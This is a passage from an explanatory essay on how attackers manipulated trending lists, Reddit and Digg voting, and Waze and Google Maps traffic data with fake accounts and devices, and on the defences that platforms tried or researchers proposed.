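The researchers reported the flaw to Twitter in July 2019, and the company acknowledged the attacks. They reported it again in June 2020, and Twitter said it would pass the details to the relevant team. That same month, Twitter announced that it had removed 7,340 accounts from a Turkish political network, but the researchers could match only 77 of them to the trend attacks. The attacks were still continuing in February 2021.

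*Analyzing Activity and Suspension Patterns of Twitter Bots Attacking Turkish Twitter Trends* (Elmas, 2023) followed the accounts for longer and raised the total to about 212,000. Twitter had removed or disabled them in bulk at least six times since June 2018, but the operators replaced them each time. The operators seem to have kept accounts in reserve or bought old ones, since 65% of the accounts that still existed had begun attacking more than a year after their creation and only 14% within three months. Accounts that had attacked many times were no more likely to disappear than accounts caught once.

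The removals reduced the problem for a while. The average daily share of fake phrases in Turkey's top five fell to 21% in 2020, rose to 30% in 2021, and dropped to 10% in March 2022 after a large removal. By November 2022 it had doubled. In April 2023, a month before Turkey's general election, it varied between 9% and 35%, and the flaw had still not been fixed. In one attack in February 2023, 200 accounts posted a phrase meaning "Elon Musk ruined Twitter" within the same minute. The phrase ranked first in Turkey and eighth worldwide.

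Twitter could have made this method useless by subtracting deleted posts from the count, whoever had written them. Attackers would then have had to leave their posts up, where readers could report them and the owners of stolen accounts could see them. Elmas and colleagues also suggested heavily penalizing a trend for each deleted post. That seems riskier, because a rival could suppress a genuine trend by posting its phrase and deleting the posts, much as website owners used bad links against competitors. With subtraction, the rival's deleted posts would only cancel their own effect on the count.

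Attackers could also replace the random words with sensible posts, which a language model can now write about any phrase at almost no cost. Elmas tested a detector that ignores the text and looks for abnormal spikes in posts per minute. With complete data on each trend, it caught 98.1% of the attack tweets, and 97.8% of the tweets it flagged were part of an attack. With only a 1% sample, it caught 69.9%. Platforms have the complete data, so they can use this method much more effectively than outsiders can.

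### Trending lists in 2025 and 2026

X (formerly Twitter) describes its current method in *Trends Recommendations*. The software extracts phrases from posts, discards those from accounts X does not consider credible, counts the rest over several periods, and scores how strongly each is trending. It excludes new accounts with few followers, which stops the fakes that are easiest to create, but the Turkish operators were already using accounts more than a year old. X does not say what happens to the count when somebody deletes a post, so outsiders can't tell from the description whether X has fixed the flaw.

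X then personalises the list. An early ranking step gives a trend's similarity to the user's interests 50% more weight than its trend score, so someone who follows only gardening may never see a betting slogan that reaches the national list. Users can choose an unpersonalised list for a location, and in the European Union the trends beside the main feed are not personalised.

Users' clicks on trends can also affect later rankings. X trains one of its ranking models continuously on how users respond to trends, which is online learning, and retrains another at intervals. A false trend that attracts curious people can therefore supply favourable data to the model that ranks it. X also says that staff monitor trends and may hold one back until they have more context. A fake trend that gets through may look even more authoritative if Grok summarises it. The Blaze's *X launches Stories feature,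 pushing news to users* reports that X has had Grok write summaries of trending stories for paying subscribers.

Users on X can also undo a repost and make it again, which puts the same post back into followers' timelines. Toya and colleagues examined 4.43 billion reposts of popular posts that X had classified as Japanese, from April 2025 to March 2026. Repeats were rare, occurring in 0.2% of all user-post pairs, but one account repeated a single repost more than 4,000 times. Later growth in a post's audience depended less on the number of repeats than on the estimated reach of the accounts making them. The study did not test whether repeats affect trends. Any popularity list can avoid the problem by counting distinct accounts instead of actions.

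X also continues to remove accounts in bulk. In August 2026 it announced that it had found a network of 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts (Nitzberg, 2026, *X reveals foreign adversary behind fake accounts disseminating anti-data center messaging*). About 200 of them had posted about American data centres. A researcher at Clemson University found that most of the bots X had blamed for opposition to data centres had received no engagement (Stan, 2026, *X's Chinese data centre bots had almost no audience*). Accounts that nobody reads are unlikely to persuade many people, but they can still raise a count, and the accounts behind the Turkish trends did not need readers either.

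Outsiders now have less data to check such cases. In *Information Operations Exploit APIs to Manipulate Social Media*, Pote, Flammini and Menczer (2026) studied 43 influence operations that Twitter took down between 2018 and 2021. Knowing which apps had sent the posts modestly but consistently improved the detection of coordinated accounts. X has since removed that information from the data it provides.

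YouTube updates its trending charts about every 30 minutes. It considers how many views a video has, how fast they are growing, where they come from, the video's age, and how it compares with other recent uploads from the same channel. It excludes views from advertisements on YouTube, so advertisers can't buy a place that way. Comparing a video with others from its own channel helps small channels and probably makes a burst of paid views more valuable to them.

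In July 2025 YouTube closed its general Trending page and kept charts for particular categories, such as music videos and film trailers. According to Social Media Today, the company said viewers no longer shared one set of viral videos. A category chart reaches fewer people than a general list, so a false entry does less damage, but getting onto the chart may take fewer fake views. Goncalves and Ng, in *Global YouTube Trending Dataset (2022–2025)*, point out that researchers lost a rare public list that was the same for everyone in a country. Personalized lists limit how far a fake trend spreads but make it harder for outsiders to notice.

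### Speed against resistance

Suppose a list includes any phrase that averages ten posts a minute over some window. The table shows how many posts a group needs to get a new phrase onto the list and how long a genuine story takes to appear.

| Window | Posts needed | Delay for a local story (40 posts a minute) | Delay for major news (4,000 posts a minute) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 50 | 75 seconds | Under 1 second |
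| 1 hour | 600 | 15 minutes | 9 seconds |
| 24 hours | 14,400 | 6 hours | 3.6 minutes |

Four hundred accounts posting once each could easily reach the five-minute list but not the hourly one. The number of posts an attack needs equals a genuine story's rate of posting multiplied by its delay, so for the local story, each extra minute of delay means an attack needs 40 more posts. A longer window hardly delays major news. It mostly delays small stories, such as a burst water main or a school closure.

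A long window also makes the list slow to drop old stories. If 20,000 people post about a football match in one evening, the match could stay on a 24-hour list until the following evening. An operator can partly correct this by requiring a phrase to be active in both a long and a short window. X counts activity over several periods, so it could apply such a rule, but it does not say how it combines the counts.

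Another option is to keep the short window but delay each new phrase by 15 minutes, then count the posts again, leaving out any that their authors have deleted. This would have stopped most of the Turkish attacks in their original form, since the posts were usually deleted within ten minutes. It would also delay news of an earthquake by 15 minutes. The operator could skip the delay when many long-established accounts in the affected area post independently, but this would give attackers a reason to collect old accounts and fake their locations, as those behind the Turkish attacks already did.

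Operators can delay new search suggestions for longer, because people can finish typing a query without help. In 2016 Google told users on its help page that a new term might take days or weeks to appear. That delay stops a one-day prank, but it would not have stopped the workers Wang and colleagues hired to search a few times a day for a month. To counter such a slow campaign, the operator has to compare the searches with something else, such as how many established websites mention the product.

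## Deciding whose votes count: Digg and Reddit

Digg, which opened in December 2004, and Reddit, which followed in 2005, were built around voting, whereas most people who type a search don't think of it as a vote. Members post links, other members vote each link up or down, and the links that do best reach a front page where far more people see them.

Brigading is when a group arrives together to vote an item up or down, usually after someone shares a link to it elsewhere. Thirty visitors can easily outvote the regular members of a small Reddit community. Reddit forbids organising votes this way, but the visitors may be real people with one account each, so a search for Sybil accounts will not find them.

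### What one vote is worth on Reddit

Until 2017 Reddit published most of the code that ran the site, including its "hot" ranking of posts. The score was:

hot = sign(s) × log₁₀(max(|s|, 1)) + t / 45,000

Here s is a post's upvotes minus its downvotes, sign(s) is 1, 0 or −1 depending on whether s is positive, zero or negative, and t is the time of submission, in seconds since a date in December 2005. Newer posts start with higher scores, and a post's score doesn't fall as it ages.

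The logarithm rises by 1 whenever s grows tenfold, which makes up for 45,000 seconds (12.5 hours) of age. A post with 100 net votes therefore ties with one that has 10 and was submitted 12.5 hours later. The table shows how much age one more upvote makes up for.

| Net votes before | Age offset by one more vote |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3 hours 46 minutes |
| 10 | 31 minutes |
| 100 | 3 minutes |
| 1,000 | 20 seconds |

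The formula doesn't use the time of each vote, so the same votes in any order give the same final score. Early votes still matter more, because they arrive while the total is small and help decide whether anyone else sees the post. A new post starts with its author's own vote. Nine friends can raise the total from 1 to 10, which lifts the post as much as submitting it 12.5 hours later would. A post with 1,000 votes would need 9,000 more for the same gain.

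An older version of the code multiplied the time by the sign of s, so a post whose net score fell to zero lost all credit for being recent. By late 2013 that credit was worth about 5,600 points, and a single downvote on a new post could put it below every post with a positive score. The programmer Ian Greenleaf drew attention to this in 2013, and Reddit later changed the formula to the one above.

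Reddit's "best" order ranked comments differently. It estimated what share of all readers would like a comment, then used the low end of the statistical range, so that one upvote would not beat fifty mostly favourable votes. With the settings in the published code, a comment with n upvotes and no downvotes scored n/(n + 1.64). Five upvotes with no downvotes scored 0.75, while 40 upvotes and 10 downvotes scored 0.72. An author and four friends could therefore beat a comment that most of fifty strangers liked. The method corrects for luck in a small sample, but it assumes that the voters are a fair sample of readers.

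Reddit stopped publishing the code in September 2017, and the live ranking has changed since. The home feed now uses machine learning to predict what each user will respond to, so there is no longer a single list in which a brigade can push a post up. Reddit has kept a "hot" order that depends on votes and age, but outsiders don't know the current weights.

Reddit made one earlier change because a community had learned to exploit early votes. In 2016 the moderators of r/The_Donald, a forum for Donald Trump's supporters, kept pinning new posts to the top of the forum's page. Subscribers quickly voted for these posts, which moved them onto r/all, a list of posts from across the site. Reddit adjusted r/all that June so that no single community could dominate it, and in November it barred the forum's pinned posts from the list.

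### The effect of one planted vote

A vote can also influence the people who see the total. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) tested this in *Social Influence Bias*, using 101,281 comments posted over five months on a social news site they did not name. They randomly gave 4,049 comments an upvote and 1,942 a downvote as soon as people posted them, and left the rest as controls. Users later viewed the comments more than ten million times and rated them 308,515 times.

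The first person to see a comment with a planted upvote was 32% more likely to upvote it than the first person to see a control comment, and comments with planted upvotes ended with ratings 25% higher on average. Planted downvotes made further downvotes more likely, but they also led other users to add upvotes, apparently to correct a score they thought unfair. The final ratings of these comments did not differ significantly from those of the controls. The herding on upvotes appeared for politics, business, and culture and society, but not for general news or economics.

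*Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (Glenski and Weninger, 2017) found a different pattern on Reddit itself. A random upvote raised a post's final score by 11% on average, and a random downvote lowered it by 5%. For comments, an upvote made no significant difference, while a downvote cut the final score by 37%. Reddit sorts by votes, so a downvote can also move a comment to where fewer people will see it and offset the downvote. A designer therefore can't rely on users to repair unfair downvotes. A brigade casts many votes, and both experiments show that even one can have a lasting effect.

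### Buying votes and burying stories on Digg

Digg called an upvote a "digg" and a downvote a "bury". The journalist Annalee Newitz wrote in *The users are revolting* (San Francisco Bay Guardian, 2008) that about 10% of users submitted stories and a secret algorithm decided when a story had enough votes for the front page.

Secrecy did not stop people from selling votes. A service called User/Submitter charged $20 per story plus $1 per vote, and paid its voters 50 cents for every three stories they dugg. Newitz tested it on a blog of crowd photographs made for the experiment. Writers Write's *Wired Reporter Buys Votes on Digg* (2007) reports that the story had only one vote after four and a half hours, but reached the front page after Newitz paid. Fifty votes would have cost $70, a small expense for marketing firms that were charging clients as much as $15,000 to get onto Digg.

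Burying a story took even less effort. New stories normally stayed in an "upcoming" section for about a day, and enough buries removed them before most users could vote. According to Search Engine Journal's *3 Ways Digg Can Stop the “Bury Brigade” Dead in Its Tracks!*, users could pick a reason such as spam, inaccuracy or "OK, This Is Lame", or give none. Digg didn't show who had buried what. Groups known as bury brigades took advantage of this, including one that openly set out to remove stories about the politician Ron Paul, which it considered spam.

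Digg hired a computer scientist, Anton Kast, to write an algorithm that would favour diversity among voters and so stop special interest groups from dominating the site. Forty votes from people who rarely agree are better evidence of wide interest than forty from people who always vote together. After complaints, Digg also removed some features that gave its top users extra weight, but it still refused to make buries public.

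### The Digg Patriots

In May 2009 a group of conservative users founded a private mailing list, the Digg Patriots, to change the politics of a site they thought too liberal. A blogger exposed them in August 2010, and their emails leaked. For *Bury Until They Change Their Ways*, Peterson read nearly 13,000 of these emails, which covered 11 months and listed almost 7,000 links as targets.

Members who spotted a new liberal story sent it to the list and asked the others to bury it. They also voted up each other's submissions. One member dugg 76,000 links between April 2009 and August 2010, about 150 a day, and submitted more than 1,600 stories, a fifth of which reached the front page. Digg's ranking counted comments as a sign of interest, so the Patriots told each other not to argue under liberal stories and to provoke arguments under conservative ones.

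The Patriots also cultivated "mutuals", unaffiliated users who agreed to follow each other's submissions. They kept the ones who voted early and reliably and dropped the others. One member wrote, "I don't befriend based on someone's politics. I look at their stats". Choosing mutuals this way probably helped the group against any rule that favoured diverse voters, since many of the people voting for a Patriot's story did not share the group's views.

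It is harder to say how well the burying worked. MediaPost's *Are Digg Patriots a Harbinger of What's to Come* repeats a claim by AlterNet, the liberal site that published the exposé, that about 100 members could bury over 90% of articles by certain users and websites within one to three hours. PR Watch's *"Digg Patriots" Shut Out Liberal Content* greatly broadens this to over 90% of liberal users' content. The emails show what the group targeted, but not how many other people buried the same stories. The blogger who exposed the group said that at most about 29 members took part on a good night. Digg had about 30 million visitors a month, but only a few of them voted on any new story, so 29 people might still have been enough to bury one.

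Some Patriots used several accounts, which broke Digg's rules. Slashdot's *Buried By The Brigade At Digg* argued that this violation was a distraction, because a group that recruited openly and used one account per member could have done as much harm. Peterson notes that the campaign can also be seen as a minority getting out its vote on a site where the majority would otherwise always win.

That defence applies better to diggs than to buries. Other users can still judge a story that a group votes onto the front page, but they don't get to vote on one that a group buries in its first hour. An operator can allow for this difference by requiring more people to remove an item than to promote it, or by sending heavily buried items to a moderator.

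Digg removed the bury button in a redesign later in August 2010 and brought it back in November. Users hated the redesign for other reasons too, including bugs and missing features, and many left for Reddit. In 2012 Digg's owners sold its brand, website and technology for $500,000.

### The relaunch of 2026

Digg founder Kevin Rose and Reddit co-founder Alexis Ohanian bought Digg back in 2025. Rose wanted alternatives to banning users. In Fortune's *Fresh off his bid to acquire TikTok* (2025), he gave the example of someone who swears in a meditation group and learns that only 2% of the audience will see the post.

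In January 2026, Slashdot quoted him as saying that Digg did not want to force everyone through the kind of identity checks that banks use. The company planned instead to combine several weaker signs of trust, such as data from a user's phone and proof that a member of a group for Oura smart rings actually owned one.

Digg let in 67,000 people by invitation, then opened to everyone on 14 January 2026. It closed two months later. The chief executive, Justin Mezzell, explained why in *A Hard Reset, and What Comes Next* (2026). Within hours of the launch, automated accounts had arrived on a scale the team had not expected. Digg banned tens of thousands of accounts and used its own tools and outside vendors, but "None of it was enough". Mezzell wrote that a community platform has lost its foundation when its votes and comments can't be trusted.

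The first spammers came because Google still gave weight to links from digg.com, so they could profit even if nobody read their posts. Marking members' links as nofollow would have been an easy way to reduce that reward, but Mezzell did not say whether Digg had tried it.

Mezzell's other explanation was that Digg had not found a market. People were loyal to the communities they already had, and moving a whole community is harder than moving one person. Digg gave only this reason in its post on X on the day of the closure, according to the Daily Dot. The two problems probably made each other worse. Bots can easily outvote the few honest members of a young site, and people who find a site full of bots have less reason to stay.

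The lack of a market seems at least as important as the bots, though Digg published no figures on how many votes were fake or how many people kept coming back, so outsiders can't tell which problem was decisive. Bots were a real problem, and Chris Messina wrote that the team at Product Hunt, where members vote on new products, worked on the same problem every day. But Reddit also attracts bots and has survived, and even with better defences, Digg would still have had to persuade people to leave Reddit.

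In May 2026 Digg returned as a quite different site. It now finds news about artificial intelligence by following 1,000 people on X, according to Engadget's *Digg is back again, this time to aggregate AI news*. Letting a chosen group decide what counts as news largely solves the problem of fake members. However, it excludes everyone else and gives anyone who wants to manipulate the site a short list of people to persuade, pay or hack.

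### Why banning accounts was not enough

In his 2002 argument about Sybil attacks, Douceur starts with a network whose computers can learn about strangers only by exchanging messages with them. One possible test is to make each stranger do some work, such as solving a puzzle that takes an ordinary computer one minute. Somebody with 500 times the computing power can then pass as 500 strangers.

Even this limit holds only if everyone takes the test at the same time. If newcomers can take it whenever they like, one machine can keep solving puzzles and opening accounts indefinitely. Websites accept new members at all hours, so a puzzle at sign-up slows an attacker down but doesn't limit how many accounts they can eventually open.

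Asking existing members to vouch for new ones doesn't solve the problem either. If a newcomer needs three sponsors, three dishonest members can admit as many fake accounts as they want, and those accounts can sponsor more. The programming forum Lobsters records who invited whom, so moderators can trace a group of bad accounts to the person who let them in.

Digg's staff were the central authority that Douceur's networks lacked, but they still needed something outside the site that is hard to duplicate, such as a passport or a payment. Banning an account deters its owner only if replacing it costs more than the account could earn.

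### Whom each restriction stops, and whom it shuts out

The simplest restriction is to ignore votes from new accounts. This stops someone who opens fifty accounts to vote with that day. It wouldn't have stopped the Patriots, who were among the most active people on Digg, or the sellers of Turkish trends, whose accounts were often more than a year old. It also ignores the votes of genuine newcomers, whom a young site most needs to keep. Slashdot, a much older news site, has gone further and closed registration. In the discussion under Slashdot's *Digg Relaunch Fails* (2026), one reader had first thought closing registration would kill the site but now suspected there was no other viable choice.

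Sites can also give more weight to votes from members with a good reputation. In 2007 Reddit's measure of reputation was karma, which rose by one point for each upvote on a member's submissions and fell by one for each downvote, according to Infowarrior's *The Wizards of Buzz*. Karma is public and easy to understand, but weighting votes by it would reward people for pleasing the majority. Anyone can also earn karma by reposting popular pictures and then sell the account. Weighting by activity is worse, because it would have made the Patriot with 76,000 diggs one of Digg's most trusted voters.

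Hiding vote totals makes people less likely to copy earlier votes, while still letting everyone vote. Reddit lets moderators hide the scores of new comments for up to a day, which is a sensible response to the experiments with planted votes. Reddit also blurs the totals it shows by adding small random changes, so a bot's owner can't easily tell whether Reddit counted the bot's vote. Someone with 200 bots can get round this by having them all vote at once and looking for a large jump in the total. Blurring doesn't exclude anyone, but it also prevents honest users and researchers from checking the count. Digg's secret buries had the same drawback, and people learned how the Patriots worked only through a leak.

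To stop a brigade, an operator can discard votes from people who arrive through a link on another site. This works against casual visitors from a hostile forum, but organised voters can avoid it by opening the front page and searching for the title. The rule also discards the votes of people who followed a link from a friend or a newspaper, and Digg had encouraged such visits by offering publishers a "digg" button for their own pages. Some Reddit moderators asked members to use "no participation" links, which had a prefix in the address that hid the voting buttons, but anyone could remove the prefix. A milder rule than discarding all outside votes would count them only if regular members also liked the post.

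Charging for accounts works best against people who need a lot of them. Digg had charged its earliest supporters $5. If each of 20,000 banned accounts had cost $5, their owners would have lost $100,000. Readers of Slashdot pointed to Something Awful, a forum that has long charged $10 to join and has human moderators who ban paying members. But at $5 per account, a marketer who needs fifty votes would pay only $250 and could reuse the accounts. A fee also keeps out people who can't afford it, have no bank card, or don't want to connect a payment to what they post.

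Proof of personhood aims to give each person one account without telling the site who they are. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) describes such a system. An issuer, perhaps a government, checks once that an applicant is a real person who has no credential yet. The person's device can later show a website that it holds a valid credential by using a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of proving a statement without revealing the data behind it. The device also gives each website a different code, which stays the same whenever the person uses that site. A site can therefore recognise a second account, but two sites can't compare their records to track someone.

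This would stop one person from running a thousand accounts, which was apparently the main problem at the new Digg. It would not stop a thousand people from renting out their credentials, and User/Submitter's voters sold real votes for about 17 cents each. It also would not have stopped the Patriots who used only one account. It would be most likely to shut out people who lack documents or don't trust the issuer, including dissidents with good reason for their distrust.

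Digg's plan to check that users own a product has a narrower use. In a group for smart rings, the check would keep out most outsiders, but the manufacturer could still pass it because it has plenty of rings. The check would also exclude people who are thinking of buying a ring and want to ask owners about it.

### Earning weight by being useful

All of these rules judge voters by something other than the quality of their votes. In *The Influence Limiter*, Resnick and Sami (2007) proposed a more direct test for systems that predict whether a particular user will like an item. Each rater starts with almost no influence and gains more only when their ratings improve the predictions.

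Suppose the system predicts a probability q that Anna will like a film. A rating from Ben would move the prediction to p if the system trusted him fully. Ben has a reputation R, and his weight w is R or 1, whichever is smaller. The system moves only part of the way:

new prediction = q + w(p − q)

When Anna gives her own verdict y, which is 1 if she liked the film and 0 if she didn't, Ben's reputation changes by:

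w × [(y − q)² − (y − p)²]

The bracket compares the squared error without Ben's rating to the error if the system had trusted him fully. He gains if his rating improved the prediction and loses if it made it worse.

If Ben starts with a reputation of R = 0.01, and the prediction is q = 0.5 without him and p = 0.8 with full trust in him, his rating moves the prediction only to 0.503. If Anna likes the film, the squared error is 0.25 without him and would have been 0.04 with full trust, so his reputation grows by 21%, to 0.0121. After 25 such successes, he has full weight. If Anna dislikes the film, he loses 39% of his reputation.

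The same arithmetic limits what an attacker can do. The errors lie between 0 and 1, so a reputation can never fall below zero. Because the error is squared, a rating never harms the actual prediction by more than the reputation the account loses for it. An account can therefore never do more net damage than its starting reputation, even if it gives good ratings for a year and then starts giving bad ones. A thousand Sybil accounts that start at 0.01 can add at most 10 to the total squared error. If they start at 0.0001, they can add at most 0.1, which is less than the error from one completely wrong prediction.

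This protection makes honest raters wait longer, but not in proportion. Lowering the starting reputation a hundredfold only raises the number of successes Ben needs from 25 to 49. The limit on damage still grows with the number of accounts, so a site that lets people open millions of them needs a very low starting reputation or some charge for joining.

The method also depends on Anna's verdict. Someone who controls Anna's account can praise his own raters, though if the system keeps separate reputations for each user, he would mislead only himself. A shared front page has no single user whose verdict applies, so the operator would have to decide who judges whether a political story deserved its place. If the majority of members decides, people with minority views will find that their votes count for less because they disagreed, which was the Patriots' original complaint about Digg.

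## Checking user reports against other evidence: traffic and map data

Navigation apps learn from their users, as Digg did, but whether a road is blocked is a matter of fact. Operators can therefore check a report against data from other drivers, road agencies and aerial photographs. Digg had no similar way to check a vote, because no fact outside the site settles whether a story deserves the front page. Checking reports helps only if the operator uses evidence that the person behind the report does not also control.

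### How phones and reports become a traffic map

Google Maps and Waze, which Google bought in 2013, collect two kinds of input. Phones running the apps send their positions at intervals, and the software works out how fast traffic is moving on each road. Drivers can also report a crash, a closure or an object on the road.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2015), in *Defending against Sybil Devices in Crowdsourced Mapping Services*, drove simulated cars along empty roads at night to work out how Waze handled user reports. A report stayed on the map for about 30 minutes. Waze asked drivers who came near to thank the reporter or answer that the event was "not there", and it removed the report after two "not there" answers in a row. An attacker could keep a false crash report on the map by sending a second fake car to thank the first.

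Waze marked a road as congested when its speed fell below a threshold, which was 40 mph on a highway with a 65 mph limit and 15 mph on a residential street with a 25 mph limit. If no other Waze user was on the road, one slow car was enough. When slow and fast cars passed together, the displayed speed fitted this formula:

speed = (S₁ × N₁ + S × N₂) / (N₁ + N₂)

N₁ and N₂ are the sizes of the larger and smaller groups, S₁ is the speed of the larger group, and S is the plain average over all the cars. If ten real cars drive at 65 mph and nine fake ones at 10 mph, the plain average is 39 mph, which would count as a jam, but the formula gives 53 mph, which would not. With two more fake cars, the fake group becomes the larger one and the formula gives 22 mph. An attacker therefore had to outnumber the Waze users on that stretch of road at that moment, which could take hundreds of fake cars on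 a busy motorway but only one on a country lane at 4 a.m.

Waze estimates the travel time of each route, recommends the quickest, and recalculates during the trip. A false jam diverts drivers only if it makes their route appear slower than the best alternative, so an attacker can most easily move traffic between two roads that take almost the same time.

### Fifteen false drivers on a campus

In 2014 two students at the Technion, a university in Haifa, created a fake traffic jam on Waze with help from two advisers. *Exploiting Social Navigation* (Ben Sinai, Partush and colleagues, 2015) describes several attempts that failed before one worked. The team ran the Waze app on emulators, programs that imitate a phone, and gave each one false GPS positions. Parking these simulated cars along a campus road had no effect, perhaps because Waze treated them as drivers who had just opened the app. Moving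 them along the road at gradually lower speeds also failed.

Traffic on the campus was always slow, and Waze seemed to compare current speeds with earlier ones. So the team first had the bots drive at 70 km/h for 20 minutes, then slowed them down. With 15 bots, Waze showed a jam with an average speed of 8 km/h. Its recommended route across the campus changed from a 1.5 km route to a 1.6 km one, and the jam stayed on the map for about 20 minutes after the bots stopped.

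Waze compared reports with a road's history, but it had learned that history from the same users, and fifteen bots changed it in 20 minutes. A baseline built from several weeks of traffic would have taken much longer to distort, though it would also have been slower to adjust to a new speed limit.

Press reports described a larger attack than the students' paper did. Gizmodo Australia wrote of thousands of fake users, and Gravé-Lazi reported in *Technion students find way to hack Waze, create fake traffic jams* that the jam lasted for hours and made motorists leave their planned routes. The paper documents 15 bots and a changed route recommendation, but does not count any drivers who followed it.

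### A thousand ghost cars on one server

A laptop can run only about ten emulators, which limits the size of such an attack. Wang and colleagues removed this limit by working out which messages the Waze app sent to its servers and writing a short program that sent the same ones. A single server could then run 1,000 simulated cars, which they called ghost riders, using 2% of its processing power. They could also register 1,000 accounts in a day with another script.

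The researchers drove 1,000 ghost riders at 15 mph along a secluded Texas highway. A jam appeared on Waze after five minutes and lasted the full hour of the test, although all the ghost riders connected from the same internet address. In a smaller test, three slow ghost riders that returned every ten minutes kept a jam on the map for 50 minutes, while two fast ones simulated honest drivers.

The false jams did not appear on Google Maps. But after about two minutes, Google Maps copied false reports of accidents and roadworks from Waze without verifying them. A driver who compared the two apps would have found matching reports that came from a single source.

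### Devices that vouch for one another

Wang and colleagues based their main defence on the fact that a simulated car can report any position but can't pick up a radio signal on a real road. In their scheme, when two phones appear to be close together, Waze's server sends one of them a random string, which that phone broadcasts as the name of a WiFi network. The second phone must then report that name to the server. In tests with two cars at about 65 mph, this worked 98% of the time at distances under 80 metres and less than 10% of the time beyond 140 metres.

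Each success links the two devices in a graph. An attacker can create any number of links among their own ghost riders, but can connect them to the rest of the graph only through real phones that the attacker drives around. The ghost riders therefore form a dense cluster with few links to other devices.

An existing algorithm called SybilRank finds such clusters. It starts from a few devices that Waze already trusts, such as public WiFi in a café at a known location, and calculates where short random walks along the links would end. Few walks cross into the fake cluster. A device's trust score is the probability that a walk ends there, divided by the device's number of links. The operator investigates or ignores the devices with the lowest scores.

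The researchers tested this on a simulated graph of 10,000 honest users and 1,000 fakes. They measured accuracy by the AUC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen fake scores lower than a randomly chosen honest user (0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect). When the fakes reached the honest users through one real phone, the AUC stayed above 0.983, even with 50,000 links to honest users. The attacker needed at least 500 real phones on the road to bring the AUC down to 0.5.

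Smaller groups were harder to find. With 20 fake users the AUC was 0.90, meaning that on average about 1,000 of the 10,000 honest users scored lower than a given fake. To exclude those 20, an operator would also have to distrust many real drivers. The Technion attack needed only 15 bots, so the defence is weakest against attacks of the size needed on most roads.

The defence may also work less well on a real graph than on the simulated one. Wang and colleagues generated the simulated graph from a general model of how people meet, at a stage when 99.9% of users already had connections, and they did not claim that Waze would get the same numbers. A newly launched service would have few connections to use. Drivers in remote areas rarely come within 80 metres of another user, so they would earn trust slowly on the roads where one fake car can create a false jam.

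Every phone would also need an app that could turn on a WiFi network by itself. The researchers tested Android phones and judged that the checks would use little battery, because a scan takes one or two seconds and a check could remain valid for months. The loss of privacy seems more serious. Random network names stop strangers from recognising a phone, but the server would keep a verified record of which users had been near each other. In April 2016, by contrast, Waze's app began reporting positions only while people were driving and hiding the start and end of each trip. The researchers estimated that these changes cut a typical user's location data by nearly a factor of ten.

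Ben Sinai and colleagues preferred checks made with the help of mobile networks. Waze could require a working phone number and occasionally compare a phone's claimed position with the location of the mast carrying its signal. An attacker would then have to buy SIM cards and take them to the target road, but Waze might have to pay the networks for each check.

### Ninety-nine real phones

In the summer of 2019, the Berlin artist Simon Weckert fooled Google Maps with 99 second-hand phones. He put them in a handcart, requested directions in the app on each one, and walked the cart along several main streets, including the one outside Google's office. The New Daily's *Berlin artist uses handcart full of smartphones to trick Google Maps* (2020) reports that the app showed a traffic jam and changed its directions to match. Android Authority's *A guy carted 99 phones around to create traffic jams*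 (2020) adds that each phone had its own SIM card and that no jam appeared while the cart stood still.

The evidence comes mainly from Weckert's own video, but Google did not dispute it. The company joked that it could tell cars from motorcycles in several countries but could not yet do the same for wagons. The weakness was real, since Google had treated phones moving at walking pace as slow cars.

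Weckert's phones would probably have passed both of the defences proposed for Waze, because they were real devices in the place they reported. A better check is to count phones that stay within a metre or two of each other as one vehicle. This would also stop a bus with 50 passengers from counting as 50 cars every time it halts. Somebody could still spread the 99 phones among several carts or cyclists, but needing 20 people instead of one would make the attack much less convenient.

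### Residents who wanted the cars to go away

The best-known attempts to mislead Waze came from people who lived on streets it was sending drivers through as shortcuts. In the Sherman Oaks district of Los Angeles, residents planned to report false crashes and jams to keep drivers away. TheBlaze (2014) found that drivers were still using the streets months later.

Timothy Connor tried the same in Takoma Park, Maryland, when roadworks nearby sent several hundred extra cars an hour down his street. The Daily Herald's *Traffic-weary homeowners and Waze are at war, again* describes how he reported wrecks and speed traps every rush hour. "It didn't do much", he said, and after two weeks his reports stopped appearing on the map. Traffic fell when the roadworks ended, though it remained three or four times heavier than before they began.

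A Waze spokeswoman said in 2014 that the next 50 people to drive down the street would cancel a false report just by having the app open. The company had an obvious interest in saying that such tricks fail, but the explanation is plausible. Connor once counted a car every two seconds, so if one driver in ten had used Waze and answered its question, two "not there" answers would have arrived within a minute.

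The residents also seem to have chosen the wrong kind of input. Ben Sinai and colleagues found that reporting an obstacle put a warning on the map but did not change Waze's routes, which depended on measured speeds, even if the user labelled the obstacle a traffic jam. The warnings may still have persuaded some drivers to take another route, but nobody compared traffic on days with and without false reports. Portland, Oregon, got a clearer result by using barrels to block through traffic on a street it had redesigned for bicycles, and the apps soon adjusted.

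### Closures that nobody is left to contradict

A map service can disprove a false crash report using location data from the phones of drivers who pass the spot. A false closure report is harder to disprove because the map sends drivers to other roads. If every driver follows the map, the service gets no phone data showing that the road is open.

In September 2026 Google Maps wrongly showed the A9, a main road through Scotland, as closed and sent drivers onto a single-lane road through villages in Perthshire. *Google Maps Glitch Wreaks Havoc In Scotland* (deCourville, 2026) reports that some drivers had to reverse to get out. *À cause d'un bug, Google Maps envoie de nombreux automobilistes* (Loupia, 2026) reports that residents could not leave their homes. Google said it had fixed the problem, but users still reported trouble days later. German drivers had faced similar false closures in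 June 2025.

Both accounts of the Scottish case describe an error, with no sign of manipulation, but a deliberately false report would have had the same effect if it had succeeded. Some drivers must have stayed on the A9, and their phones would have shown normal speeds. An operator can check for such traffic and put a reported closure on hold whenever several unconnected drivers' phones show them passing through it.

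Road agencies are a more independent source. In July 2026 Esri, which makes mapping software, began letting public agencies send closures directly to Google Maps and Waze. Mitchell reports in *Esri Opens Community Maps Road Closure Sharing to Google Maps And Waze* that more than 100 communities already contribute. An agency knows which roads it has closed, but it may not hear of a fallen tree for hours. An attacker who stole an agency's login could do more damage than a large group of ordinary users, because the apps have good reason to trust the agency.

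Expiry dates on reports limit the damage when all other checks fail. Google Maps asks drivers to confirm a reported hazard and normally removes it if nobody does. *Google Maps is flooded with incident reports that won't go away* (McNeal, 2026) describes how this stopped working in parts of the American Midwest in October 2026. Reports stayed on the map for hours or days, so honest reports of crashes became false once the wrecks were gone.

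### Map Maker and the limits of reviewing first

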